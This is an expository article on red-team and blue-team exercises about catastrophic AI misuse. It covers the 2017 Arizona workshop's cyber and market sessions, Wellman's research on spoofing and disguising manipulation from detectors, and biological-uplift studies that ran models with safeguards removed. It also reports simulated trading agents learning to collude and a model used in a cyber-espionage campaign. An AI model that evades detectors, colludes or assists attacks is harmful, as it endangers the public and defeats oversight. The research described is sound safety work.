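# Red-team and blue-team exercises on catastrophic AI misuse

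## What red-team and blue-team exercises are and how they are run

A red-team and blue-team exercise is a rehearsal of a conflict between an attacker and a defender. The red team plays the attacker and looks for ways to cause harm. The blue team plays the defender and proposes or builds countermeasures, from software repairs to treaties, that make an attack less likely, easier to detect or less harmful. A judge, often called the white cell or white team, decides whether an attack or a countermeasure would work. Armies have run such exercises for two centuries and computer-security specialists for about four decades. Since 2017, researchers, companies and governments have also run them on catastrophic misuse of AI, meaning people's deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or society-wide damage. This definition excludes accidents and harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending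 it.

For example, a small company might worry about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The red team, perhaps two people from a security firm, works out that a fake invoice would get them into the accounts office's computers, and from there they could reach the file server and the backups. The blue team, the company's own IT staff, answers that it would keep one backup copy disconnected from the network. The judge asks how old that copy would be and whether anyone has ever restored a server from it, then rules that the company would survive but lose a week of orders.

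Official definitions set further requirements for each side. In the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *red team* entry says that the attackers should also demonstrate what works for the defenders. Under NIST's *blue team* entry, the defenders must typically hold out over a significant period, in a realistic setting, and under rules that a neutral group monitors. A two-day workshop can have a neutral group, but it hardly lasts a significant period. NIST's *White Team* entry makes the neutral group responsible for enforcing the rules, scoring the teams, helping to set the measures of success and drawing the lessons afterwards. By contrast, the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines the white cell simply as coordinators or facilitators. Facilitators keep a discussion moving and need not rule on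 anything, so an exercise can have a white cell and still end without a judgement on any countermeasure.

### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the United States, the practice developed during the Cold War at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the government, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. People played RAND's Cold War Game of the mid-1950s face to face, unlike the computer-based games that soon followed, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the game. The US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in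 *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. The term later broadened. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, because an organisation sets them all up to challenge its own plans.

The method entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. According to Majumdar and colleagues, after the attacks of September 2001 the tests expanded from breaking into networks to include physical entry and deceiving employees.

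*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls red-teaming mature and well understood in computer security but "fuzzier" in AI. To "red team" a chatbot usually means only to attack it. Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, describe people ranging from security experts to crowd workers who deliberately provoke a system into harmful output. The developer may repair the system later, but nobody in the exercise defends the system during an attack or is scored on defending it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI-enabled attacks, already accepted this arrangement. It proposed red-team exercises for AI, described the blue team as "optional" and mentioned the 2017 workshop in Arizona as another recent effort with the same aim. Majumdar and colleagues now argue for a dedicated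 blue team that works with the attackers through the whole life of a system.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about computer-security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack, a scan of the target or an analysis of its weaknesses, and none of the computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Some teams may have planned carefully without writing it up. Still, a successful attack is hard to interpret if nobody agreed beforehand what the attackers were imitating.

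### The steps of an exercise

The first step in an exercise is to turn somebody's worry into written objectives and a statement of what would count as success. Billy Hurley reports in the trade publication IT Brew that Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the technology company Booz Allen, asks every client why they want an exercise at all. Another practitioner told Hurley that people without a clear plan end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Unclear objectives are an old problem. Members of the Defense Science Board task force said that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams themselves.

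The organisers then write a scenario based on the objectives and what they know about real attackers. It includes a starting situation and often further events to release during play. Sinha and colleagues want it to contain an explicit threat model, which describes the goals, resources and methods of a particular kind of attacker. A company preparing for ransomware can base these on recent attacks, but organisers of an exercise on catastrophic misuse have few past cases to draw on and must partly guess. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop held to inform UK government policy. Participants thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown or slow-building ones.

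The organisers use the scenario to list the expertise they need, then choose two teams and a judge to match. The Defense Science Board valued imagination highly in red-team members and warned that many very talented people lack the temperament for it. It also described a typical failure, in which the red team thinks like its own side instead of like the adversary.

During preparation, the teams receive their briefing material and the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues explain that in computer security these rules set the scope, the limits on what attackers may touch, the legal protection for people who act in good faith, and the timetable for disclosure. An exercise on weapons also needs a rule about information hazards, which are true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The organisers have to decide in advance who may see a worked-out attack and whether anyone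 writes it down.

The red team then presents a route, a complete series of steps for carrying out an attack. The blue team tries to break it, ideally at a chokepoint, a step that many routes share, so that one defence affects all of them. In a longer exercise the red team adapts and tries again, which tests the countermeasure against an attacker who knows about it. The exercise produces a record of who did what and in which order. The red team also needs the freedom to surprise the blue team. Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military event, was supposed to give the opposing force some free play. The Defense Science Board judged it "more demonstration than experiment" because the organisers had orchestrated events so that there was no room for free play.

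The judge applies the success criteria to the record and returns verdicts. In an exercise on a working computer system, much of this is simple observation, since the intruder either got in or did not. In a discussion exercise, the judge can rely only on expertise, and two competent judges may well disagree, so "cannot tell" has to be an available verdict.

The after-action report records what happened and what should follow, drawing on verdicts, observers' notes and players' comments. Under the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's standard doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the report should include strengths, areas for improvement, an assessment of each capability and a list of corrective actions, with an improvement plan attached.

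Follow-up means carrying out the corrective actions by changing plans or systems, and ideally testing again. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. Good red-team work can be wasted at this stage. In a US missile-defence programme that began in the 1990s, teams of about half a dozen young officers and civil servants designed, and often built, devices to get a missile past the defences. They had recent engineering degrees and no classified information about the defences. The teams completed over a dozen missions and demonstrated several devices in flight, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the defence programme had changed much as a result. The Board had a higher opinion of the US Navy's long-running review of submarine security, which reported directly to a senior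 official outside the submarine programme who had the power to order corrections.

### Four formats

The steps stay roughly the same across formats, but the evidence at the end differs a great deal.

In a panel debate, experts argue the attacker's and the defender's case in front of a judge or an audience. The closest format in the FEMA doctrine is the workshop, a meeting meant to produce a document and, usually, a consensus. A panel is cheap to run and can cover many threats in a day. It can show that informed people are able to think of an attack, but not that the attack would succeed or how likely anyone is to try it. It can also show whether they can think of an answer on the spot, though a blue panel without one may only have run out of time.

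In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a prepared scenario that unfolds in turns. FEMA lists recommended revisions to plans, policies and procedures as the main product of these exercises. The format suits that purpose because it exposes problems such as a missing telephone number or two agencies that each expected the other to act. But because players only describe what they would do, the exercise can't test a claim like "we would detect that within an hour".

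Controlled studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with an AI system than without it. The researchers divide participants at random into a group with the system and a comparison group without it, give both the same task, and subtract:

uplift = (success rate with AI) − (success rate without AI)

If 30 of 100 people succeed with the system and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +22 points. So even with 200 participants, an apparent 50% relative improvement is compatible with no effect or with a doubling of the success rate. A study of this design is the only one of the four that can separate what the AI contributed from what people would have managed without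 it. Its results are specific to the systems, participants and task that the researchers chose, and it yields no countermeasure unless they include a defence as one of the conditions.

In a technical contest, attackers target a working system or a faithful copy of it, while defenders detect the attacks and make repairs. The 2018 report on malicious use suggested contests of this kind, like the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which the US defence research agency DARPA had machines find and repair software flaws. A contest can show that a given attack works on a given system and that a given repair stops it, which is the best evidence about a countermeasure that any of the formats provides. A failed attack shows only that these people, with these tools and this much time, did not get in. Nobody can stage a real biological attack from beginning to end, so a contest on that kind of threat tests one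 step, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, and the other steps have to be assessed by argument.

### Sorting countermeasures by stage and maturity

Countermeasures act at different stages of an attack. Some prevent it by denying the attacker a tool, a material or an opening. Others detect it, respond to it by limiting the harm while it is under way, or help people recover afterwards. FEMA uses a similar list of five categories (prevent, protect, mitigate, respond and recover), with no separate category for detection. Detection should have its own category in cases of misuse because an alarm does nothing by itself, so a defence that consists only of alarms is incomplete.

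The second difference is how far anyone has got with building the thing. Four levels are enough to compare exercises, provided that each has a test:

| Level | Definition | The company's offline backup |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone has named the countermeasure and the step of the attack that it would affect. No design exists that another person could carry out. | "Keep a copy off the network." |
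| Plan | A written design states what to do, who would do it and what they would need (money, access, legal powers). Nobody has built or tried it. | The IT manager writes a schedule and a budget. |
| Prototype | A working version exists, and someone has tried it against an attack or a realistic stand-in. It does not yet protect the real target in normal operation. | Staff restore one server from an offline copy in a drill. |
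| Deployed | The countermeasure operates routinely where a real attacker would meet it. | Every server copies to offline storage each night. |

The definitions apply to laws and procedures as well as to software. A slogan such as "regulate the suppliers" is an idea, a drafted rule with a named enforcer is a plan, a pilot with a few suppliers is a prototype, and a rule that is in force and enforced is deployed. In doubtful cases, a countermeasure gets the highest level whose definition it fully meets.

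A mature defense is not necessarily effective. A deployed filter may be easy to evade, and a deployed repair may cover only half of the systems that need it, so coverage and test results need to be reported separately. An exercise also gets credit only for advancing a defense along the maturity scale. If the company already had its offline backups before the red team arrived, the exercise may have confirmed their value, but it did not produce them.

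## The 2017 Arizona workshop on worst-case uses of AI

An early attempt to apply the red-and-blue format to AI was the workshop "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes", held at Arizona State University on 24–26 February 2017. About 40 scientists, computer-security specialists and policy experts used a panel debate to discuss how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Eric Horvitz, who ran a research laboratory at Microsoft and later worked on screening DNA orders, organised the workshop with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who directed the university's Origins Project. Tallinn and Elon Musk funded it.

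The sessions were private, and almost everything the public knows about what people said there comes from a Bloomberg article of 2 March 2017, which the news site TechCentral republished. The workshop's design is better documented. The programme, the Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), appears with a participant list and the organisers' instructions in a set of documents released by the US Department of Justice. CBS News' *Massive trove of Epstein files released by DOJ* dates the release to 30 January 2026. In a letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), the department explained that a new law required it to publish nearly all its records from the investigations of Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Independent websites have transcribed the workshop papers and place them in Data Set 9 of the department's *Epstein Library*. A separate House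 Oversight release includes a page of the programme with the same wording. The papers show how the workshop was meant to run, but a name in them shows only that the organisers expected that person to attend.

### Scenarios and teams

Before the workshop, each participant could submit a worst-case scenario, which had to be realistic, use technology that existed or looked possible, and take place 5 to 25 years in the future. The organisers combined the submissions with their own ideas, grouped them into six topics, and chose one bad outcome for each. Bloomberg reported that the people who submitted the "winning" scenarios led the panels, while the organisers wrote that they had chosen the panel chairs by interest and background. Both may be true, since several chairs had also contributed to the text of their scenarios.

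| Topic | Chair | Outcome for discussion | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Michael Wellman | Traders use AI to deceive other traders on a large scale | Misuse |
| Democracy, information and identity | Shahar Avin | Personalised propaganda and forged audio, video and text destroy trust in information | Mostly misuse, partly slow social change |
| War and peace | Bart Selman | Highly automated armed forces react to a false signal and start a war | Misuse if somebody forged the signal, otherwise accident |
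| Cybersecurity | Kathleen Fisher | Malware that makes its own decisions attacks a network and perhaps spreads beyond it | Misuse, then accident if it spreads |
| Goals and side effects | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | A program that schedules work in data centres takes over more and more computers | Accident |
| Long-term social influences | Gireeja Ranade | Medical AI gradually gains control over how people live | Slow social change |

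Only the market and cyber topics start from somebody who deliberately uses AI to do harm. The information topic also includes such people, but the programme's sample story does not. In that story, media companies earn money from personalised content, and some of the billions of unsupervised versions of advertisements seriously harm less privileged readers. The last two topics have no attacker. The engineers of the data-centre program want shorter waiting times, and the makers of the medical assistant mostly succeed in making people healthier. None of the six topics covers biological or chemical weapons, the subject of several later exercises.

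Each topic had a red team and a blue team of four or five people each. The Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop*, a participant list that the organisers revised on the opening day, has 29 names. Bloomberg reported "some 40" people, and the difference may be observers or staff. Those listed came from universities, Microsoft, OpenAI, DARPA, the office that coordinates US intelligence, a NATO cyber-defence centre and several institutes concerned with extreme risks from AI. Nearly everyone had a role in two topics, and six people played red in one and blue in another, which gives defenders some practice in thinking like attackers. Because a small group had to cover everything from stock exchanges to hospitals, some people inevitably sat on teams outside their own field.

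### Instructions and timetable

Krauss and his co-organisers (2017) set the tasks in an email to participants, *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*, four days before the start. They asked the red team to look for ways of "increasing the cost, duration, or inability to address the outcome". The team could also propose mechanisms or arguments that made a successful defence less likely. The task had to be broader than playing an attacker, because a program that takes over computers by mistake has no attacker. But this also meant that the red team could do well by making a given disaster worse, without setting out a complete route to it.

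Blue's task was to prevent the outcome, make it less likely or reduce the harm if it happened. The organisers suggested designs, best practices, policies, regulation and treaties. They also asked what evidence might give an early warning, so that people could gather resources in time. They didn't ask who would carry out a countermeasure, what it would cost or how anyone could test it. A team could therefore do everything the organisers asked and produce only ideas, the lowest of the four levels of maturity.

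The preparation was short. The chairs were to circulate their presentations by Thursday evening if possible. On Friday each topic's team had a meeting of 30 minutes, which red and blue seem to have shared, since the organisers used "team" for the whole group and "subgroup" for each side. People could talk further after dinner. On Saturday and on Sunday morning, each topic then had a session with this timetable:

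- 10 minutes for the chair's overview
- 15 minutes for the blue panel
- 15 minutes for the red panel
- 45 minutes of open discussion among all participants

This adds up to 85 minutes per topic and eight and a half hours for all six. The blue team had less than a fifth of each session to speak alone. It spoke before the red team, so it had to answer the chair's scenario before hearing red's improvements and could respond to them only in the open discussion. The email shows the plan, and the chairs may have run their sessions differently. Krauss and his colleagues called the workshop an "experiment" when they thanked people for agreeing to come.

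### The cyber session and its verdict

Fisher, who chaired the computer science department at Tufts University, presented the cyber scenario under a slide that read "What could possibly go wrong?" The weapon in the programme is an "autonomous cyber warrior", which a state builds to enter an enemy's isolated network, learn its way around, hide, and decide when to do damage. Its makers can hardly communicate with it once it is inside, so they must give it flexible orders and accept that it may misjudge the situation. Criminals might later obtain a copy and use it against banks or companies. Bloomberg compared the idea to Stuxnet, "but stealthier and more autonomous". Stuxnet was a computer virus built to attack Iran's nuclear programme that escaped into the wider world.

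The scenario's contributors thought such weapons would probably start to appear in less than 15 years. Their evidence was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an August 2016 contest between machines that find software flaws. The winning machine then came last in a tournament against human teams, but the contributors expected that gap to close as it had in chess and Go. Later automated contests are a better test of that forecast than the workshop's discussions.

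The blue team argued that defenders would find an attack of this kind more easily than simpler malware, because advanced AI would need a lot of computing power and communication, and defenders can observe both. The red team replied that attackers could hide this activity behind something innocent. Fisher gave Bloomberg the example of an addictive video game that would cover the attackers' work while unsuspecting people played it.

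The two teams may have been picturing different networks. Malware inside an isolated network, as in Fisher's scenario, sends out very little, so blue's point about communication is much weaker there. The point about computing is stronger, because a program that cannot connect to a distant machine has to do its reasoning on the victim's own computers. Red's video game could hide a great deal among the millions of ordinary machines on the open internet, but the operators of a power station ought to notice a popular game on their control computers. Resolving the disagreement would have required estimates of how much computing the malware needed and how much unexplained activity the defenders normally tolerate. Bloomberg reported no figures from either side.

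Bloomberg reported that the blue team had not done well, according to John Launchbury, who directed one of DARPA's offices. The article doesn't put his answer in quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's summary of a longer one. The Origins Project programme lists Launchbury as one of the four members of the red team for this session, along with Jeffrey Coleman, Vinh Nguyen and Mauno Pihelgas. He also contributed to the scenario. Bloomberg mentioned only his job at DARPA.

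Nobody else had the job of deciding, either. The programme lists a chair, a red team and a blue team for every topic but no judge, and the organisers' email doesn't mention one. Fisher, the other person who described the exchange to Bloomberg, had presented the scenario and helped to write it. The Bloomberg article includes no comment about the session from anyone on the blue team.

So "not well" is most likely one side's opinion of its opponents. The programme shows which team the organisers meant Launchbury to join, and he could have switched, but there is no sign that he did. His opinion is still useful because he knew the subject well and had heard the arguments, though it would be stronger evidence if he had conceded that blue had won. The session produced a plausible defence and a plausible way around it, but no independent finding on whether blue's detection method would work.

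### The market session

Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wrote much of the market scenario. Markets are attractive to anyone who can deceive other traders automatically, because trading is almost wholly electronic, decisions have to be faster than people can make them, and the rewards for a good strategy are large. The programme's main example of existing deception is spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The trader profits from the price movement and cancels the false orders.

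The blue team suggested detecting manipulators the way antivirus programs detect known malware, by comparing trading behaviour with a database of known tricks. The analogy may have come from Yan Shoshitaishvili, a computer-security researcher who was on the blue team for both markets and cyberattacks. His teammates were two other computer scientists and a physicist, Frank Wilczek, and nobody on the participant list came from a financial regulator or a stock exchange. Wellman told Bloomberg that the approach could be useful in finance. He was on neither team for this topic, so his cautious approval is a little more independent than Launchbury's verdict, although he too was judging answers to his own scenario.

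But a database of known attacks wouldn't include the new tactics of a manipulator who keeps changing them. Wellman and his co-contributors had written in their scenario that adaptive manipulators "may persistently evade known detection methods". Bloomberg didn't report whether the red team made this objection. With a second round, the blue team could have tried to repair the idea, perhaps by finding a way to add attacks that nobody had yet seen.

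### Wellman's research on manipulation and detection

Wellman's research group later built something close to that repair, but its work had begun before the workshop. In slides from June 2016, Wellman (2016) asked whether a computer could learn manipulation strategies, whether anyone could detect manipulation reliably in market data, and whether "spoof-proof" trading agents were possible. The slides also contain a real spoofing pattern from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, so at least one regulator could already recognise some known tricks. The blue team's proposal fitted work Wellman already had under way, and there is no documented sign that the proposal influenced that work.

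Wang and Wellman began by modeling the attack. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, they simulated a market with an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Some of their artificial traders ignored the book, while others used it to predict prices. Spoofing works on traders who use the book because they learn from orders that a spoofer placed to mislead them. Wellman's slides had shown a spoofer exploiting such traders and moving the market price.

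One possible defence against spoofing is to hide part of the order book. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) studied such a market in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*. They then designed spoofers that probed the market to uncover the hidden part, but the effort and risk of probing exceeded the gains. The study was a small red-team and blue-team exercise, and it included the second round that the Arizona timetable lacked. The defence doesn't depend on having seen the attack before, but hiding orders also deprives honest traders of information.

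For the detection problem, Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, set up a contest between a regulator and a manipulator who disguises trades. Their model has three parts, and in Wang and Wellman's description they work together as follows:

1. A generator takes a manipulator's stream of orders and alters it to look like the activity of a normal trader, while trying to keep its manipulative purpose.
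2. A discriminator tries to tell the altered stream from normal trading.
3. A simulated market evaluates the manipulation in the altered stream.

The third part is necessary because a manipulator who behaves exactly like an honest trader would fool any detector but would no longer manipulate anything.

In the experiments, the normal trader was a market maker, a dealer who continually offers both to buy and to sell. Wang and Wellman present examples in which the altered orders mimic that dealer's pattern of offers and look qualitatively different from the original manipulation. In the simplest version of blue's database, an entry for the original might well miss the disguised version. But the same generator can produce many new varieties of manipulation, and Wang and Wellman suggest, based on their examples, that a regulator could use these to train a better detector. All the orders came from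 a simulation, so the results don't show how often such a detector would catch real manipulators or accuse honest dealers.

This research counts as a prototype, so it went further than the idea from Arizona. That progress can't be credited to the workshop, because Wellman had posed the question eight months earlier. His description of his purpose recalls the blue team's database. He told the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, that his group wanted to "characterize the signature" of AI manipulation in the laboratory, so that people could detect it and design markets less vulnerable to it. He added that financial firms are secretive about their methods and that academics did not know how much manipulation was already automated.

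More recent work has the same problem with evidence. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) compares several controls on automated traders, including traders built on large language models, and cites Wang and Wellman as earlier work on how manipulation and detection adapt to each other. The paper fits part of its simulation to data from the Nasdaq exchange but has no independent labels showing which real trades were manipulative. Without such labels, a researcher can measure little beyond how well a detector finds attacks the researcher invented.

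Harm is also hard to measure. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, a simulated trader manipulates a reference price because it holds outside investments that depend on that price. Some versions of the trader follow simple rules, and others learn by trial and error. When the trader manipulated the price, all traders' combined gains rose, even though gains within the market itself fell. A regulator who looked only for overall losses among traders could therefore miss the manipulation.

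### What the workshop published

Bloomberg reported that the organisers hoped to start conversations, raise awareness and combine ideas from different disciplines. Launchbury hoped the policy experts would bring about concrete steps, such as agreements on rules for cyberwar and automated weapons. Krauss said the Origins Project planned to make materials from the sessions public and might hold further workshops on one or two of the scenarios. No such materials appear to have been published, nor any after-action report listing the countermeasures and who should take them up.

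The closest thing to a statement of results came from a participating institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER wrote in a short notice that there had been "numerous actionable take-home messages". It named further study of the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, and scope for new regulation of automated finance and healthcare. These are areas in which someone might look for a countermeasure, but they barely count as ideas because they don't specify a rule, a regulator or a technical design. CSER was also hardly a detached observer, since two of its researchers had chaired sessions and Tallinn had co-founded the centre.

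The best-known report related to the workshop is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared a year later with 26 authors. It grew out of a different meeting, though people could easily take it for the Arizona workshop's report. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired that meeting, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, the same week as the Arizona workshop. CSER listed automated hacking, targeted propaganda and autonomous weapons among its subjects. According to the report's appendix, it was based in large part on notes from the Oxford meeting, together with its authors' earlier and later research.

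The report's documented link to Arizona is a brief mention of the exercise, citing the Bloomberg article. Five participants in Oxford were also on the Arizona list: Brundage, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Tallinn and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. All except Tallinn co-wrote the report. Ideas could have travelled in either direction, because CSER had contributed several scenarios to Arizona with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, and participants sent in their homework before the Arizona meeting began. No public source attributes a particular recommendation to the debates in Arizona.

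The report is narrower than the Arizona programme. It leaves out accidents and indirect social effects, and considers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, whereas the homework covered the period after that. It predicts that AI will make existing attacks cheaper and so available to more people, make new attacks possible, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. It applies these predictions to digital, physical and political security. Its four main recommendations are that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers consider possible misuse when choosing and publishing their work, that the field borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of experts join the discussion.

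*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists its more concrete countermeasures in an appendix of open questions. They include a rule for telling developers privately about a flaw in an AI system before publishing it, and a chip that would stop anyone from copying a trained AI model without first deleting the original. The appendix also covers assessing the risks of research before publication and proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, though the Oxford participants were very sceptical about such proofs. Most of these were only ideas in 2018, but some had precedents in computer security, where it was already common to warn developers of flaws privately. The paper leaves open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

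The Oxford workshop led to a public research agenda, while the Arizona workshop did not. A difference in design may help explain this. Participants in Oxford discussed attacks and defences in separate group sessions, without opposing teams. A smaller group stayed for a second day, agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which measures looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants for comment. The Future of Humanity Institute later reported that the workshop's results had gone into that agenda. The Arizona timetable ended with the last discussion, and the instructions didn't assign anyone to choose among the proposals or write them up. Two meetings can't show which feature made the difference, and the Oxford chairs may simply have wanted a publication more.

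### Which scenarios have since occurred

The period covered by the homework began in 2022, and most of it is still ahead. The predictions on the information topic have come closest to happening so far. Contributors expected fake audio and video that nobody could distinguish from real recordings, and software that by 2030 could write an email in the style of a close friend. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The US communications regulator later fined the political consultant behind the calls.

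The war scenario also included a forged statement by a national leader. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, the president denied it almost at once, and it had no known military effect. It fell far short of the forgery in the scenario, which had to be good enough to deceive an opponent who had only moments to respond.

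Most of the evidence on markets comes from simulations. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, finds that trading programs which learn by trial and error can discover how to collude and manipulate prices for profit without being told to. This is an accident rather than misuse, unless a firm knowingly lets it continue. Outside simulations, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered US share prices in May 2023, but there is no public evidence that its maker traded on it. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman still spoke of AI manipulation mainly as a prospect, saying that "supercharged manipulation is likely".

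In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. This matches a passage in the programme about automating the skilled labour behind the most sophisticated intrusions. Fisher's scenario also required malware that hides in an isolated network and chooses when to strike. The espionage campaign is not an example of that, since people made the main decisions.

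None of these cases caused mass casualties or damage to a whole society. Some of the forecasts also described developments that had already begun. The programme cited a 2016 demonstration of machine learning that wrote deceptive messages to Twitter users, and Bloomberg's reporter remarked in 2017 that technology to sway elections and new AI-assisted cyberattacks were in use or technically possible.

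## Studies that test attackers only: AI help with biological and chemical weapons

The Arizona workshop did not cover biological or chemical weapons, but researchers have since run some of their most careful experiments on this kind of misuse. They worry that a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could give an amateur help that used to require a trained specialist. Several groups have studied this with a red team and no blue team. The better designs measure uplift, the added help the AI provides, against a comparison group.

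### RAND's study of attack planning

In an early RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is out of date, but the design is still a good introduction to how such studies work.

The attackers worked in cells of three. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each cell include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. They wrote four scenarios, each giving a fictional attacker an aim, a location, a target population and a set of resources. One attacker was a doomsday cult and another a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM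 B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the 12 cells at random. The cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan, compared with the 30-minute team meetings in Arizona.

Four biologists and four security specialists judged the plans. They scored biological and operational feasibility separately, from 1 for an unworkable plan to 9 for a flawless one, and the researchers combined the two scores:

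viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalises a plan that is strong in one respect but very weak in the other. One cell scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given 2.88. The judges first scored the plans individually, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained that score first, followed by the judge who had given the highest. After the discussion, all the judges scored the plan again.

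Plans from the cells with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans from the cells without it scored 3.52. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable enough to help plan a biological attack.

Only four of the 12 cells worked without AI, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for AI's effect. The study therefore rules out a very large improvement in the quality of the plans, but not a moderate one.

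Differences between the teams also mattered more than access to AI. Mouton and colleagues added three cells with AI access outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, that cell's plan did not go through the judges' formal meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. According to the researchers, the cell's members also owed their good biology score mainly to reading academic papers, and their skill with safeguards made no difference.

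LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the models' knowledge and their safeguards. An attacker who could remove the safeguards might have got more help. Most later studies avoid this problem by testing versions of the models with some or all safeguards switched off.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

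RAND's judges did not assess the laboratory work needed to carry out a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help with that work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools.

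All participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but were not taught the biology. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

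The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +6 points, though any interval is rough with so few successes.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and sized the trial on the assumption that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is poor evidence that AI made no difference.

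Partial progress is more informative. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect (a ratio of 1), but they estimated a probability of about 85% that AI gave at least some benefit. AI seems to have given a modest benefit, although an unplanned analysis deserves less trust than the main measure.

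The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit was not larger. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones about equally often. The models often made mistakes when participants needed help with DNA sequences, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

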